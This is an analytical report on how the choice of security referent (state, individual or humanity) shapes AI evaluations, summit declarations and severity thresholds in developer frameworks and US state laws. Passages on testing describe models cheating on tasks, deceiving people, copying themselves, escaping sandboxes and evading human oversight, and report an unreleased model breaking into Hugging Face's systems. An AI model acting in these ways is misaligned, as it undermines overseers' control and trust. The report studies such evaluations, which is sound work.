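# How the choice of security referent shapes which AI harms evaluations measure

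## What a security referent is

In security studies, the field of political science concerned with danger and protection, a referent is the person, group or thing that someone is trying to keep safe. The term is useful for thinking about artificial intelligence (AI) because one AI model can endanger very different things at once. Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes software, answers questions about chemistry and chats with millions of people. A defence official will want to know whether it endangers the country, while a consumer lawyer or a parent will be more interested in whether it endangers its users. Some researchers will ask whether it, or a more powerful successor, endangers humanity. All of them may say they care about "AI safety", but a test of whether the model endangers the country may not show whether it endangers its users.

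Three terms cover these cases. The state referent is a country, including its government, territory, infrastructure and power relative to rivals. The individual referent is particular people, including their lives, health, rights, dignity and livelihoods. The species referent is humanity as a whole, above all its survival and its control over its own future. These referents overlap, since anyone who dies in a pandemic is a person, a citizen of some country and a member of the species. The choice still matters because it determines which loss counts as the reason to act, and often how much loss it takes before anyone acts.

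### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Security traditionally meant a state's military capacity to defend itself against outside threats to its survival, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts. Around the end of the Cold War, a group of scholars wanted to extend the term to poverty, human rights and the environment. Ole Wæver, then at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, warned that if security meant military defence and also x and y and z, the word would end up covering the whole social and political agenda. Baele and Thomson quote the passage in *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter. Wæver thought these scholars had skipped a step, since nobody had explained how a problem comes to count as a security problem.

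Ole Wæver, with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, set out a theory of "securitisation" in *Security* (1998). It describes how an actor tries to justify exceptional measures by telling an audience that an issue threatens the survival of a referent. The actor is usually somebody with authority, such as a minister, though a lobby group can try it too. The audience may be the public, a parliament or a small circle of officials. The measures fall outside the ordinary rules, as war, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights do. If the audience accepts both the danger and the measures, the actor has securitised the issue. Otherwise, the actor has made only what *Security* calls a "securitising move".

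The theory draws on the philosopher John Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that changes the world rather than merely describing it, like "I do" at a wedding. On this view, a leader who calls something a security matter is claiming a special right to deal with it. The theory does not settle whether the danger is real. Critical Legal Thinking compares road deaths with terrorism. Traffic kills many more people each year, but most societies treat it as a fact of life, while governments since September 2001 have used terrorism to justify wars and surveillance programmes. The number of deaths therefore does not by itself decide what a society treats as a security threat, and AI testing may not follow the number of people harmed either.

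The theory's weakest point is probably its account of the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, point out that the audience's acceptance is supposed to decide whether securitization succeeds, but that the 1998 book gives only vague criteria for recognising acceptance. There can also be more than one audience. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go to war.

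In the original theory, securitisation succeeds only with an existential threat, emergency action and a break with the usual rules. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* lists several scholars who have questioned whether the emergency element should be decisive. A company that tests a product before releasing it is not suspending normal politics, so most AI testing is not securitisation in the strict sense, even when the language around it is dramatic. But every risk assessment has a referent, which makes the referent a more useful concept here than securitisation.

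The Copenhagen School mostly regarded securitisation as bad because emergencies leave less room for argument. Some of its critics reply that certain problems, such as climate change, are grave enough to justify it. People who believe that AI could end human life tend to reason as these critics do.

### Country, person, species

National security is the oldest of the three frameworks. Its referent is the state, and it usually assumes an opponent. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, describes it as security "against" a threatening other, who must be deterred. An alliance such as NATO applies the same logic to a group of friendly states. Daase (2010), in *National, Societal, and Human Security*, traced how the concept of security grew over about fifty years and measured the change along four dimensions, one of which was the referent.

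The best-known statement of the individual referent is the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1994*, which introduced "human security", a concept that ties security to people instead of territory and to development instead of arms. The report defines human security as safety from chronic threats such as hunger, disease and repression, and protection from sudden, hurtful disruptions of daily life, at home or at work. It groups the threats under seven headings (economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political), which cover both job loss and torture. It also notes that people can lose their security slowly and silently. When UNDP's field offices asked people around the world what security meant to them, a shoe-mender in Thailand said he felt secure when the children had enough to eat.

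Buzan argued that the security of states and other collectivities is distinct from the security of individuals and cannot be reduced to it.

"Existential security" is a clearer label for the species referent than "human security", which Gasper notes can mean the security of the human species as well as that of individual people. The international relations scholar Nathan Sears developed existential security into a policy framework. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, takes humankind as the referent and "anthropogenic existential threats" as the danger, meaning threats that people have created and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute published after his death, gives nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence as examples.

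| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent | The state | Individual people | Humanity |
| Core value | Survival and independence of the country | Life, dignity and a secure livelihood | Survival of humanity |
| Typical threat | A hostile state | Hunger, disease, crime, repression, job loss | Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic |
| Protector | Government, armed forces, allies | Governments, communities, international bodies, people themselves | States and global institutions |
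| Time horizon | The present rivalry and the next war | Daily life, now and in the coming years | Many generations |

Sears gives the intergenerational horizon. This report infers the horizons in the other two columns from their typical threats, and a defence planner who thinks in decades could reasonably dispute the first of these.

### The quarrel over "humanity"

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, think the trouble with humanity as a referent is that it looks like the least partisan of the three, since it leaves nobody out. They argue that a single "humanity" hides how unequal people are, both in their exposure to extreme dangers and in their part in producing them. Those who spoke for humanity and civilisation also often excluded some people. Whoever decides what humanity needs protection from, and by what means, will do so from a particular country and with particular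 interests. Hobson and Corry fear "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", with a global security elite working inside the existing international hierarchy and calling its own preferences universal.

How much these two complaints weaken the case for the species referent depends on the danger. The first, about unequal exposure, loses most of its force if everybody dies, because exposure is then about as equal as it can be. It is stronger for catastrophes short of extinction, where the poor would very likely die first, and for the question of who runs the risks to begin with. The second, about who gets to speak, holds in every case, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Hobson and Corry do not say that it does, and they credit Sears with making explicit what other writers on existential risk had left unexamined.

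Sears still wanted a separate framework. Security, he argues, means protecting some referent from threats to its survival, and that referent need not be a state. In his view, humanity now faces such threats, existing frameworks handle them badly, and the national security framework could even make them worse.

A state that relies on nuclear deterrence to protect itself accepts some chance of a war that would destroy far more than the state. Lewis-Jones cites a war game about Taiwan, run by teams from a Washington think tank and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. Writing on human security in 1994, UNDP judged that people had always exaggerated the prospect of collective suicide by nuclear weapons, and that poverty was the real and lasting threat. That view is reasonable if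 one starts from daily life, but it is easy to see why Sears wanted a different approach.

Sears's later work was less hopeful about the remedy. In his dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind, and found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. Lewis-Jones similarly argues that existential security will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. People who want to protect humanity therefore often have to make their case to officials responsible for national security.

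### Threats and risks

Sears wrote of existential threats, while most of the field he joined writes of existential risks. Hobson and Corry object to using the terms interchangeably. A threat, such as a hostile army at the border, is direct and looming. How it would lead to harm is fairly clear, and in national security its cause is normally an adversary. A risk can be distant and uncertain, and concerns the conditions that make a future harm possible, such as anyone being able to buy the ingredients of a bomb.

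The difference matters because a conflict with an adversary can end in defeat or peace, whereas the response to a risk has no natural end, since there will always be more conditions to control. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry discusses other scholars' claim that the language of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical or less than existential dangers. Hobson and Corry give the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet and preventive policing.

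AI testing deals mostly with risks. When testers find that a model can give competent advice on making a poison, they have found a condition that makes poisoning easier, not a poisoner. How much that should worry anyone depends on how many poisoners there are and what else stops them. Confusingly, people in AI use the phrase "threat model" for both the condition and the poisoner.

### How developers test AI models

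An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. They set it tasks, such as breaking into each of a hundred computer systems, and may give it tools and many attempts, or use a version that does not refuse harmful requests. The result is typically the share of tasks the model completes. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Some teams also measure "uplift", which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. They compare a group of volunteers who use the model with a similar group who have, for instance, only a search engine.

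A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers present the model with a temptation, such as a programming task it cannot finish honestly but could easily fake, and count how often it cheats and how often it reports the problem. A very capable model may cheat rarely and a mediocre one often, so capability and propensity tests cannot replace each other.

Both examine the model. To learn what a model causes when people use it, researchers also have to examine the people, for example by following users for some weeks and comparing them with non-users. If the harm is loneliness or bad medical decisions, much of the evidence comes from the users.

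Testers use a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and to whom, to help choose their tasks. Many leading developers publish a safety framework, which contains their rules for testing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. A severity threshold sets how much harm a risk must involve to fall within a framework or law, often as a number of deaths or a sum of money. When these developers release a model, they usually also publish a system card, which describes the model and reports its test results.

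These pieces form a chain: referent, severity threshold, threat model, test, reported result. Someone decides whom to protect, and that suggests how large a harm must be to count. The threshold rules some threat models in and others out, testers build tests for those that remain, and the results go into the system card, where most readers first see them. People don't have to work in this order. A laboratory may start with a test it already has and justify it afterwards, or lawmakers may set the threshold for reasons of their own.

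Teams with different security referents can evaluate the same skill, such as finding flaws in software, in very different ways. A team with the state referent might set its threshold at an attack that cuts off power to a region. Its threat model would be a foreign intelligence service that uses the AI to get into the grid, so it would test the model on a simulated control network and report the share of attempts that succeeded. For a team with the individual referent, harm to one person could be enough to meet the threshold. Its threat model might be a violent former partner who wants to read a woman's messages, and it would report how often the model helps a user with no technical training break into her phone. A team with the species referent would look for steps towards loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It would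 put the model in a sealed computing environment and report whether the model can find a way out and, in a second test, whether it tries to without being asked.

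## Whom summit declarations set out to protect

Governments have made their most public promises about AI at four summits: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). None of these promises is legally binding, but officials from many countries had to agree on the wording, so any referent in a final text had some political support.

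Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government (2023). The Seoul summit produced three documents, collected in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration and a statement of intent on safety research, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer statement. Fifty-eight states, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement, according to the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries and two international organisations as supporting the New Delhi text. China is missing only from the Seoul texts. MLex (2024) reported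 that it attended the ministers' meetings there but did not join the agreements.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to be protected? | People in daily life; potential victims of a catastrophe ("the good of all") | The public, "including vulnerable groups" | "people and the planet", workers, consumers, developing countries | "all sections of society"; humanity as a beneficiary |
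| From what? | Bias, loss of privacy, deceptive content; "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Chemical and biological weapons; models that "evade human oversight" | Inequality, market concentration, energy use, unreliable information | Mainly lack of access and skills; unspecified "potential security aspects" |
| By whom? | Governments, and especially developers of the most capable models | Developers, governments and their safety institutes | Governments, the United Nations and other international bodies | Countries, through voluntary platforms; "industry-led voluntary measures" |
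| What testing? | "safety testing" and "evaluations" of the most capable models | "credible external evaluations" where risks could be severe; shared test data | None of models; observatories for jobs and energy | None; a shared collection of "tools, benchmarks and best practices" |

The words "extinction", "existential" and "national security" do not appear in any of the four summits' declarations or in the Seoul ministers' statement. "Humanity" appears only in the New Delhi text, whose signatories want humanity to share in the benefits of AI and enjoy a prosperous future. The Bletchley signatories did worry about catastrophe, but they did not specify whether it would strike a city, a country or the whole species.

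That vagueness probably helped them to agree. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough that groups can cooperate around it without agreeing on what it means. Wang recalls that at the time of the Bletchley summit Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Harris was applying the vocabulary of the species referent to one person. The Bletchley text could cover that woman's case, since it mentions both privacy and deceptive content, but its signatories did not promise a test that would help her.

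### Which referents the testing promises serve

The Bletchley Declaration begins with individuals. It lists areas of daily life where AI was already in use, including housing, employment, health and justice, and calls for fairness, privacy and the protection of human rights. It describes all of these issues as critically important, but mostly points to existing international forums and "other relevant initiatives" to address them.

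The declaration discusses testing in connection with "frontier" AI, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some dangerous specialised systems. With these systems, they worried about deliberate misuse and loss of human control, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave developers a strong responsibility to test such models and asked for plans to measure "potentially harmful capabilities". The declaration's concerns therefore include a tenant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects for a flat, but its testing agenda does not. This arrangement can be defended because many countries already had laws on discrimination and data protection, whereas hardly any public body in 2023 knew how to test a frontier model.

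On the summit's second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing, with leaders from ten countries and the EU, but not China, and representatives of ten AI companies or divisions. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement to collaborate on testing new models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". "National security" appears four times in this short document, each time first in the list. So the state referent, absent from the main declaration, came first in the agreement on testing. China's absence may explain part of this, since it is awkward to plan for national security with a main rival. The group also included the safety of the population and "significant societal harms", so the state was not its only referent. It wanted models tested both before and after release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security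 Institute) to carry out such tests, and the institute's first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models.

The ministers in Seoul were more specific about the dangers, saying that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. Such weapons kill individuals and could in the worst case threaten the species, but the limit to non-state actors reflects a government's point of view. The ministers pointed to existing law, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, for governments' own conduct. They also counted a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" as a possible severe risk, for example if it deceived people or copied itself without permission. This is a loss-of-control threat model, though the ministers did not use the term or say that humanity was at stake. Elsewhere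 they listed both capabilities and propensities among the things to consider when assessing a model's risks.

Individuals appear mainly in the Seoul statement's section on "inclusivity", which covers vulnerable groups, education and equal access. One testing promise also concerns them, since the ministers wanted test methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. Such methods could help a patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice in Swahili.

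Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made their own promises in Seoul. The text is archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The company would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with input from trusted outsiders such as its home government, and explain how it would tell when a model was close to them. It would not develop or release a model if it could not bring the risk below a threshold.

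The companies did not say for whom a risk had to be severe. They also promised to "prioritize research on societal risks", which could include many harms to individuals, but that promise came with no threshold and no duty to stop. A company could keep both promises and still have far stronger obligations about rare disasters than about common injuries.

### Paris, and the two governments that did not sign

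The Paris signatories shifted the emphasis to individuals and to differences between countries, writing about working conditions, gender equality, consumer protection and the gap between rich and poor countries. They wanted a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs and welcomed another observatory, with the International Energy Agency, to track its energy use, but they promised no tests of models.

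An observatory is often better than a capability evaluation for measuring diffuse harms. Testing a model's translation skills, for example, doesn't show how many translators have lost work. The Paris signatories promised to measure society rather than models. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports a similar commitment from companies at the New Delhi summit, which agreed to work together to produce evidence about AI's impact on jobs, skills and productivity.

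Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and noted that Britain had signed other Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

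The US government gave no official reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, as the Law Gazette noted. Reports before the signing suggested that it disliked the wording, including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. The best evidence of its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and promised to "safeguard America's advantage" by having the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips.

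Both governments were concerned with the state. The British wanted more attention to what AI might do to a country's security, while Vance wanted to protect America's lead and, in the speech, treated foreign regulation as a danger to it. The British view gives officials a reason to commission more tests, but officials who share Vance's view might see tests as a burden unless the tests help American companies win customers.

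Concern about national security is unlikely to fully explain why Britain did not sign the Paris declaration. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, which does not contain the phrase "national security". A year after Paris, Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi text, which has less about security than the British complaint would suggest. But the New Delhi text omits the words "sustainable" and "inclusive", does not mention the UN dialogue on AI governance that the Paris signatories had supported, and describes nearly every initiative as voluntary. Those changes fit the reported American objection and the British remark about global governance at least as well as they fit concern about national security.

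### From New Delhi to Manchester

The New Delhi declaration discusses danger less than the other three, though it has the most endorsers. They want wider access to AI, more training and more efficient use of energy. On security, they recognised the development of a "Trusted AI Commons", an online collection of technical resources that includes benchmarks anyone can use and adapt. No government or company committed to running these benchmarks on any model.

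The G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dated 2 September at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, continues in this direction. It opens with the promise of a new era of industry and addresses productivity, competitiveness and the revival of factories before the effects of AI on the workforce.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

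Burnham's appeal for humans to stay in control puts the species referent first, which the signatories of the four summit texts never did. The plan for independent checks is also closer to a promise to test than anything in the Paris or New Delhi texts. But there is no agreed compact yet. If "independent checks" comes to mean checks on whether people can still control a model, the compact will do little for someone who gets bad medical advice from a model, unless its sections on incidents and beneficial use are strong.

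### Threat and risk in American texts

Summit declarations are compromises, so they do not show what each participant would have written alone. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied 25 "speech acts" about AI in the United States. These were documents, statements and articles from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press, chiefly CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", taking an initial list from securitisation theory and adding codes after a first reading. They then counted how often each code occurred and how often two occurred together.

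"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, ahead of "risk" with 1,135. "Protection" (388), "threat" (383), "impact" (293) and "adversary" (255) were much rarer.

| Code | Total uses | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,367 | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 659 | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Militarization | 575 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
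| Regulation | 457 | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |

Passages about regulation often discuss risk but almost never mention an adversary. Those about militarisation mention an adversary more often, and none mentions a catastrophe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see two ways of talking about security here, similar to Corry's distinction between threats and risks. Threat language supports urgent, exceptional measures, while risk language supports prevention through more or less ordinary regulation.

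Three US government documents on AI differ much more in how they present the danger than in whom they are meant to protect. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all the codes in the document and "militarization" 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. In a Congressional Research Service report, "militarization" made up 43.7%. Biden's order still has national security as its referent, as the other two documents do.

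Technical organisations mostly wrote about protecting humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this "macrosecuritization", a term from Buzan and Wæver for securitisation on a global scale. Their main examples are three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants warned of catastrophic risks to humanity and recommended international governance. Among the exceptions, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote an essay about protecting the "free world" from rivals such as China, and the conservative agenda Project 2025 took a similar position. Two of the 25 texts did not treat AI as a security matter.

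The researchers suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so that a defence body looks for enemies while an administrative department looks for things to regulate. Threat language was also more common in documents from Donald Trump's first term, and risk language in those from Biden's, but the researchers considered this evidence inconclusive.

The study's main weakness is its selection of texts. The researchers searched government websites for documents that dealt with AI in the context of national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which favoured their finding that government documents lean towards national security. Several of the technical organisations they chose exist largely because their members worry about catastrophe. A search of the labour department's website, or a sample of civil rights groups, might well have made the individual the leading referent.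 As it stands, the comparison is almost entirely between the state and humanity.

Counting can also mislead, because long reports contribute far more codes than short statements and the word "control" can refer to control over an AI system, export controls or arms control. The 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, consists of one sentence, in which the signatories call for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". It contains the word "risk" twice and names no adversary. The researchers nevertheless classify it as threat language, because of its urgency and because extinction is an existential danger. That reading is defensible, but the words alone would have led to the opposite one. Word counts also cannot show whether an agency later ran a test, or which harm it tested for.

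Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the effects of securitisation depend less on the referent than on how people frame the threat and what they do about it. For example, a government might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology because it fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. It would be acting for its own security, but other countries would become safer too. Making companies guard their models against Chinese theft would also benefit other countries, since the models would become harder for criminals to steal. But governments that care mainly about winning the AI race are likely to militarise the technology and take fewer precautions. In an extreme case, a country might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead.

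This is a good objection where the interests of the state and the species coincide, as they do over engineered pandemics. A test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen serves both interests. The objection is less convincing for individuals. The researchers list cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as the global dangers that states share. A government could not use any of the measures they discuss to find out whether a model gives worse advice to poor people or encourages a teenager to stop eating.

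### From a promise to a test

The Seoul company commitments are a good case for testing whether declarations affect evaluations, because they had a deadline by which a promise should have led to a published result. Even so, it is hard to say how much they changed. The UK government wrote in its press release that companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already". Some developers had evidently started before the summit and would probably have continued without it. The deadline may have prompted the others to act, and *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. But each company decided what counted as severe, so the commitments had more influence on whether a framework existed than on which harms it covered.

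The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations would work together on thresholds for severe risks. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and commended the progress on safety before moving on to other subjects.

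The smaller group at Bletchley had also wanted outside testing of models before release, which depends on the developer's cooperation. More than two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that gave assessors more access could substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors published. Such influence can let a developer narrow the choice of referent long after a summit has ended.

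In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU stated their "shared ambition to develop an international network" of government institutes, and the institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. At that meeting, the US Commerce Department announced the network's first joint exercise, in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. These topics have little to do with the weapons and loss of control that the ministers had called severe risks. They are closer to the needs of ordinary users, although the testers chose them for a pilot meant mainly to teach them how to test together. In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and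 Science, dropping the word "safety".

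## How severity thresholds decide which harms are tested

At the Seoul summit, governments promised to work out shared thresholds for severe AI risks, but they presented none at the Paris summit. Developers and lawmakers have written their own, which differ widely. An incident that kills 51 people can count as a catastrophe under Californian law, while OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" in its main safety framework for a toll in the thousands.

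### The definitions

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The risks covered by that framework include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident, though other harms may also count as severe. When it announced the second framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

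OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, called Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still groups its capability tests under the 2025 framework's three headings: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

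Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, describes severity without numbers. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it means the term in its plain sense and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. Google DeepMind (2025) uses the phrase "expected harm at severe scale" in the September 2025 update to its framework. Meta's framework of February 2025 focuses on devastating and possibly irreversible harm to humanity. The August 2025 version of xAI's framework is more exact. It sets the bar for malicious use at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that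 evaluates AI models, lists many features that such policies share, including rules on when to test and when to halt development, but notes that each policy is unique.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident with one of a few listed causes. OpenAI's version of the casualty threshold mentions only fatalities, so it is narrower than the statute's, which also counts serious injuries.

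New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after she and legislators agreed on amendments to align it with California's law.

| | How large? | In a single incident? | From which causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
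| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No such rule | Three areas, which OpenAI chose by five criteria |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion, among other severe harms | Yes, for those figures | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No number | No such rule | Mainly chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
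| California, SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Yes | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model, evasion of control |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No such rule | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised acts by a model that would be crimes |

### Three invented harms

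The three invented harms below illustrate the effects of these differences. Their figures are not estimates of any real risk.

Harm A is a terrorist attack with a chemical weapon that an AI model helped to make. It would kill 200 people and has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. The expected toll is 0.01 × 200, or 2 deaths a year.

Harm B comes from a flaw in a chatbot with a billion users. Each year the flaw gravely injures one user in a million, perhaps because the chatbot tells people with an unusual illness to stop taking a medicine. These 1,000 injuries are separate cases in separate places.

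Harm C is human extinction after an AI system escapes human control. Its yearly probability is 0.01%, so with a world population of 8 billion, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year.

An expected toll is an average over many imagined years, and in nearly all of them A and C would kill nobody. B's victims are injured rather than killed, so the comparison with A is rough, but anyone who ranks A above B on expected toll must think one death is worse than 500 grave injuries. C's expected toll is far larger than either, but it also depends most on a guess. It would still equal A's if C's yearly chance were only one in four billion. Anyone who accepts this multiplication therefore has to worry about C even at probabilities that no one could ever check.

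### Size

Harm A, a terrorist attack that kills 200 people, is too small to be a severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Harm B injures 1,000 people in its first year, just short of the framework's threshold of "thousands", but reaches it in the second, because the definition has no time limit and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. On size alone, harm B's scattered injuries are closer to OpenAI's definition of severe harm than the attack is.

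Most of these definitions measure how bad an outcome would be if it happened, and they describe its likelihood only in vague terms. In California a risk must be "foreseeable and material", but lawyers could dispute whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance is material. OpenAI asks for a plausible causal path to the harm. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" at least suggests weighting the damage by its probability. Without that weighting, C counts as eight billion deaths however unlikely it is, which favours the species referent.

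A threshold set in dollars depends on the value of what is lost as well as the number of people who lose it. A billion dollars is the value of 1,000 houses at $1 million each, or of 200,000 houses at $5,000 each. AI-assisted fraud would therefore reach a billion-dollar threshold far sooner in a rich country than in a poor one, even if it ruined fewer people. Damage to power grids, ports and banks quickly reaches a billion dollars, so a dollar threshold suits evaluations that take the state as the security referent.

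If the referent is the individual, any minimum number of victims is hard to justify, because a person who dies alone loses as much as one who dies among thousands. A developer can still say that its framework is for large disasters and that other rules cover the rest. In 2025 OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk in its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, and now checks only whether a model has reached "High" or "Critical". The company said the lower levels had played no operational part in its work.

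The exact number of deaths in a severity threshold probably affects testing less than it seems to. OpenAI's two definitions differ at least 40-fold in deaths and 200-fold in dollars, yet the capability levels in the two documents are nearly the same, so one set of test results could serve for both. In both documents, the main question about biological and chemical weapons is whether the model gives a novice meaningful help with making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The levels for the most dangerous hacking skills also match almost word for word.

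A tester can measure whether a model troubleshoots a laboratory procedure, but not how many people would die as a result. The death toll affects the earlier decision about which subjects to test.

### One incident or many

Harm A is a catastrophic risk under California's definition because it would kill 200 people in a single incident and involves help with chemical weapons, which the law lists among the causes. Harm B injures twenty times the statutory number every year but does not qualify, because no incident has more than one victim. Over a century, A has about a 63% chance of happening at least once, while B would injure 100,000 people.

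The rule is practical because an incident has a date and a place, and investigators can usually find out what part the AI model played. A chatbot with a billion users will talk to many people who later fall ill or die for unrelated reasons. If lawmakers added up all those cases, the law might cover every popular product and lead to many disputes about what caused each injury.

It is also unclear where one incident ends. If a faulty update reached every user on the same afternoon and all 1,000 injuries followed within hours, a lawyer could reasonably call the update a single incident. That argument is much weaker if the flaw was there from the start and caused the injuries over a year.

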